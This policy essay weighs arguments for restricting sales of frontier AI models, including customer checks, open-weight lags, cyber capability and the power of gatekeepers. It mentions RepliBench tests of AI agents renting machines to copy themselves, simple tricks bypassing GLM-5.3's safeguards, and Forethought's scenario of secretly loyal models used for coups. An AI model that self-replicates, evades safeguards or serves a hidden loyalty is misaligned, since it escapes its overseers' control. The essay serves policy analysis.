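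Location checks would help against smuggling but not against unlicensed rental. When a company in Shenzhen remotely uses a chip in Johor, the chip is still at the location listed in its export papers.

### AI agents as customers

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an AI agent would need to rent machines and run a copy of itself on them. In the tests, the best models of the time could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. Models have improved so much since then that these failures offer little reassurance about current ones. Egan and Heim had already suggested that providers check that there is a real legal entity behind each large customer, partly to keep out such agents. An agent could still find a person or company to sign for it. The 32 chips it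 would need to run a model the size of Kimi K3 are also far below the thresholds for special checks, so it would face only the provider's ordinary checks on new customers.

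## The argument for restricting purchase and the objections to it

Customer checks, vetting and licences cost honest customers time, privacy and sometimes access, and determined buyers often get around them. The case for having them anyway rests on four premises:

1. The strongest models give a buyer something worth denying.
2. Purchase is an easier route to it than stealing a model or building one.
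3. Safeguards raise the buyer's cost, or delay the buyer, by enough to matter.
4. The gain outweighs the burden on lawful users and the power that restrictions give to gatekeepers, the companies and governments that decide who gets access.

The argument needs all four premises, but they can hold for one capability and fail for another. The first premise fails for the faction that wants to sort messages by political loyalty, because a model that anyone can download is good enough for that. Hacking is a better case for restriction. In December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building the test, though the test included no human defenders.

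### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting sales cannot deny buyers capabilities they can get by downloading an open-weight model, so the first premise depends on how far the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the lead on general benchmarks was about three months on 3 December 2026. He took the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as well was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier.

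The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The method is similar, but the index covers only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

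AISI had found a slightly shorter lag in July. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks, but only matched a model almost seven months older on a simulated 32-step attack. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. Because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, their figures do not show that the gap widened again between July and October.

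The measured lag of open models can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The evaluation company Vals, however, found a small gap in simulated break-ins. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was larger in the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21.

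With lags this short, a restriction mostly delays a buyer. If Anthropic refused a buyer Fable 5.1 at the start of September, the buyer could download a roughly equal model two months later. A buyer who only needs a certain level of ability, such as enough skill to find flaws in old software, would have to wait a few months. The delay matters more to a buyer who needs to be ahead of an opponent, because by the time an attacker has a model as good as Fable 5.1, the target may be defending itself with Fable 5.2.

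Measuring a lag in months can also be misleading. Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind, fewer than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now". If models improve twice as fast as before, a three-month lag leaves the buyer as far behind in ability as a six-month lag used to.

Not everyone can run the models they download. Mozilla's configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists at least 64 chips, twice the number assumed earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the H100 rental price used before, 64 chips cost about $1.3 million a year. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points lower than the top one. A small criminal group may therefore lag by more than the headline figures, unless it pays someone else to host the model.

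### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction reply that defenders can use a head start of a few months to repair their software. Anthropic staff make this case in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The organisations in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 ended that head start about five months after the project began. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the head start may have lasted longer than Anthropic thinks.

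*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides independent evidence by comparing 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, more than doubling their disclosures, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%.

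However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so most of the fall in the share comes from the larger number of disclosures. The study is good evidence that publishing so many flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. Anthropic also chose the organisations, and companies under Chinese disclosure rules are an imperfect comparison. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, the increase shrinks to about 40% against large companies outside China. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, which matters because an attacker can study a published fix to learn about the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for about $1,000 before the fix reached users.

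A head start helps only if defenders finish before the attackers get a comparable model and before the developer releases its own. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this condition into a mathematical model. Let defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, let attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and let the private window last τ years. If each event is equally likely at any moment, the chance that defenders finish in time is

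μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and attackers need about a year (λ = 0.95), defenders finish first 74% of the time with a six-month window. With a three-month window, this falls to 57%. If defenders need a year on average, they finish first only 32% of the time, even with the six-month window. A few months can be enough for a large software company that updates its products automatically, but probably not for a hospital with old equipment.

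The true lag may be longer. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about six months behind Anthropic instead of three. Customers cannot buy an unreleased model, so those extra months help outside defenders only if the developer gives them early access.

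### Purchase compared with the other routes

The second premise is hard to test because nobody has published reliable figures for most of the alternatives.

| Route | Cost | Time | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or vetted API account | About $85 for one long simulated cyberattack with Claude Opus 4.6 | One to two weeks or less for most vetted cyber access, by Anthropic's targets; no figure for ordinary accounts | Unknown, but the host can usually see the requests |
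| Resold access | Usually 10–30% of the official price | No figure | Unknown |
| Theft or bribery for the weights | No known price; RAND assumed budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion | No known case to measure; RAND assumed days to years | Unknown |
| Training a comparable model | About $160 million in chip rental for one run of 10²⁶ operations | 29 days on 100,000 chips, plus research and preparation | Unknown, though a large cluster is hard to hide |
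| Waiting for an open-weight model | Free to download; chips cost extra | About three months in general, six to seven in cybersecurity | Unknown, but there is no customer check |

RAND's budgets are the amounts different attackers could spend, not the cost of a theft. The training figure is also a minimum, since Forethought cites a forecast that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

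Even with these gaps, buying access is the easiest way to use a frontier model today. An account costs tens of dollars, and without one a user would have to steal a model or pay for a nine-figure training run. Buying is much less clearly the easiest way to get weights, because hardly anyone can lawfully buy a readable copy of a frontier model. Banning such sales would change little for a buyer who seemed suspicious, because sellers would already refuse them.

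The main alternative to purchase is to wait for cheaper models, which may save a patient buyer money. AISI estimated that the simulated attack that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the cheaper models got less far.

Commey's model shows how much closing one route delays a buyer when others stay open. The buyer takes whichever route succeeds first, so the rates of the separate routes add up. Suppose purchase takes a month on average, theft takes five years, and an adequate open-weight model takes six months to appear. The rates are then 12, 0.2 and 2 a year, which total 14.2, so the average wait is 12 ÷ 14.2 months, or about 26 days. Without purchase, the total falls to 2.2 and the average wait rises to five and a half months. If theft took only one year on average, the wait without purchase would be four months. Blocking purchase and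 improving the developer's security therefore each add more delay when the other is also done.

### Whom the safeguards delay

The third premise is much stronger for some buyers than for others. A state agency can try to steal the weights, and a large company can distil the model, but a lone criminal may have no alternative to an account. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and that ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years because they have fewer ways around a restriction.

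After one year, an adversary would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Immediate release would have given both the model, raising the adversary's chance of having such a model by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. On these assumptions, restriction holds back defenders more than the most dangerous buyers.

An opportunistic attacker with almost no chance of finding a substitute would gain nearly 100 points from release, so this is not yet an argument for it. Restriction looks best if the main danger is many unskilled attackers, and worst if it is a few capable states. The result also depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured.

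The evidence on whether existing safeguards work is mixed. The low prices of resold access suggest that account bans have not made it scarce. The November 2026 limit on remote computing power permits many smaller jobs, and developers have detected large distillation campaigns only after the campaigns had collected millions of answers. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes reports that tighter control of rented chips had delayed Z.ai's releases and that hidden reasoning was making distillation harder for DeepSeek. The article estimates that the Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months.

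That would lengthen the three-to-six-month lag Mozilla estimated in September by at least half, and perhaps triple it, which would probably be enough to matter. But the forecast is uncertain. Raschka still found a lag of about three months in early December, though a rule only weeks old could hardly have affected models that developers had already trained. If the next generation of Chinese models also arrives within three months of its American equivalents, the third premise will look much weaker.

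### The danger of exclusive access

Most objections to selling frontier models concern a buyer who misuses them. A 2025 Forethought paper adds the danger that a buyer or an insider might be one of the very few people with access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. If many groups had such systems, they could keep one another in check, but a small group with exclusive access could use them to plan a coup, hack into military robots or develop new weapons without needing staff who might report it.

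Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, government centralisation and AI that speeds up its own development could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Inside those companies, executives or officials could demand unrestricted models, citing security or productivity, while AI replaced the researchers who now use them. A small group might hide how capable its models had become. Forethought also worries that executives could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and that exclusive access would make this harder for others to detect.

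Its remedies include sharing strong capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Developers would also audit models for secret loyalties, forbid models to assist coups, and disclose what their models can do and how the developers use their computing power. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid a single centralised AI project unless they needed it to reduce other risks.

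This argument supports restrictions on exclusive sales better than restrictions on sales in general. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are company leaders, heads of state and military officials, who do not need to pass a customer check. Refusing to sell to ordinary buyers would not stop them and may increase their advantage. A rule that a buyer may receive a dangerous capability only if several independent institutions also have it would address the danger more directly. But each additional recipient could leak or misuse the capability, so a developer would have to choose recipients that were secure and independent of one another.

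### The power of the gatekeepers

Access controls give a few companies, and the government that can command them, the power to decide who may use the strongest models. The cut-off of foreign users in June 2026 showed how quickly that government can act. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts models with fewer safeguards, but objects that the gatekeepers often do not publish their criteria or offer recourse to those they refuse.

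RUSI compares two ways for a government to examine models. An American executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary previews that give the government access before any other partner, and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. Outsiders can contest published rules more easily than secret ones. RUSI also fears that developers who negotiate with Washington one by one will be too weak to refuse its demands, so it recommends shared industry standards to strengthen their position.

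Countries excluded by the restrictions may build their own models or turn to Chinese ones. RUSI points to a British industry group that plans its own frontier model and to Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If many countries followed Singapore, restrictions meant to protect America's lead would help Chinese developers win users.

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access will become scarce even if nobody intends to exclude allies. Developers fear misuse and distillation, so they will vet customers more strictly. They also have too few chips, and every answer from a frontier model uses computing power that could have served someone else. Leicht expects that once the US government controls access for security reasons, it will use that control in trade disputes and other negotiations. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72%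 of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, so other countries could not easily replace any access they lost.

Leicht's main remedy is for an allied country to offer an American company cheap energy for a data centre in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the company broke its promise, the country could cut off the power. The American government could still override the contract, but companies with expensive data centres abroad would have a strong reason to lobby against that. Leicht also wants more data centres to ease the shortage of computing capacity, and better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons so that developers have less reason to restrict access. That shortage limits the case against customer checks too, because price would exclude many users even without them.

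Restrictions can also leave honest defenders without tools. The researchers, many of them independent, who search other companies' software for flaws did not get Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the selected organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards and moved to other companies' software. That may have benefited those companies, but they had no access to the stronger model.

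Open weights would reach all of these defenders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that open models let defenders build local tools and depend less on central infrastructure, but this reduces risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, doubts that this example generalises, because a hospital cannot change its methods within a week as a ransomware gang can.

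The gatekeeping objection seems strongest against secret criteria, nationality rules and decisions without appeal, and weaker against the basic practice of checking buyers. A developer can publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an independent body hear appeals while still rejecting buyers who hide their owners. These reforms would not protect foreign customers from an American government order. For that, they would need another supplier or the kind of leverage Leicht describes.

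### From the premises to a policy

People who agree about the dangers can still reach different policies, because they disagree about which premises hold.

| Policy | What someone must believe to prefer it |
|---|---|
| Broad sale, with few checks or with open weights | Buyers can get nearly the same capability elsewhere, safeguards hardly delay them, or gatekeepers are more dangerous than buyers |
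| Sale with checks | All four premises hold, and the host can usually stop a bad customer before serious harm |
| Vetted access only | All four hold, and one bad customer could cause serious harm before the host reacts |
| No release | The capability is extremely dangerous, no form of sale is safe enough, and the developer can be trusted to hold it alone |

Rejecting the second premise supports broad sale where a buyer could steal the model just as easily, but it also makes better security against theft more urgent. Someone who rejects the third premise because they think safeguards fail will favour broad sale if they think the harm is modest, since the checks only burden honest customers, but will favour no release if they think the harm could be catastrophic.

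Someone can also consistently favour selling access to a model with ordinary checks but oppose selling its weights, because a sale of weights cannot be undone.

Commey compared four similar policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each was best under some assumptions, and the results depended strongly on the range of values he allowed. Better estimates of how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than further modelling.

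Not releasing a model at all requires the most trust in the people who control it. No customer can use the model, but its developer's leaders still can, and so can any officials who can command them. Anyone who fears the scenario Forethought describes, in which a small group has exclusive access, should want independent outsiders to know what the model can do and to share control over access to it.
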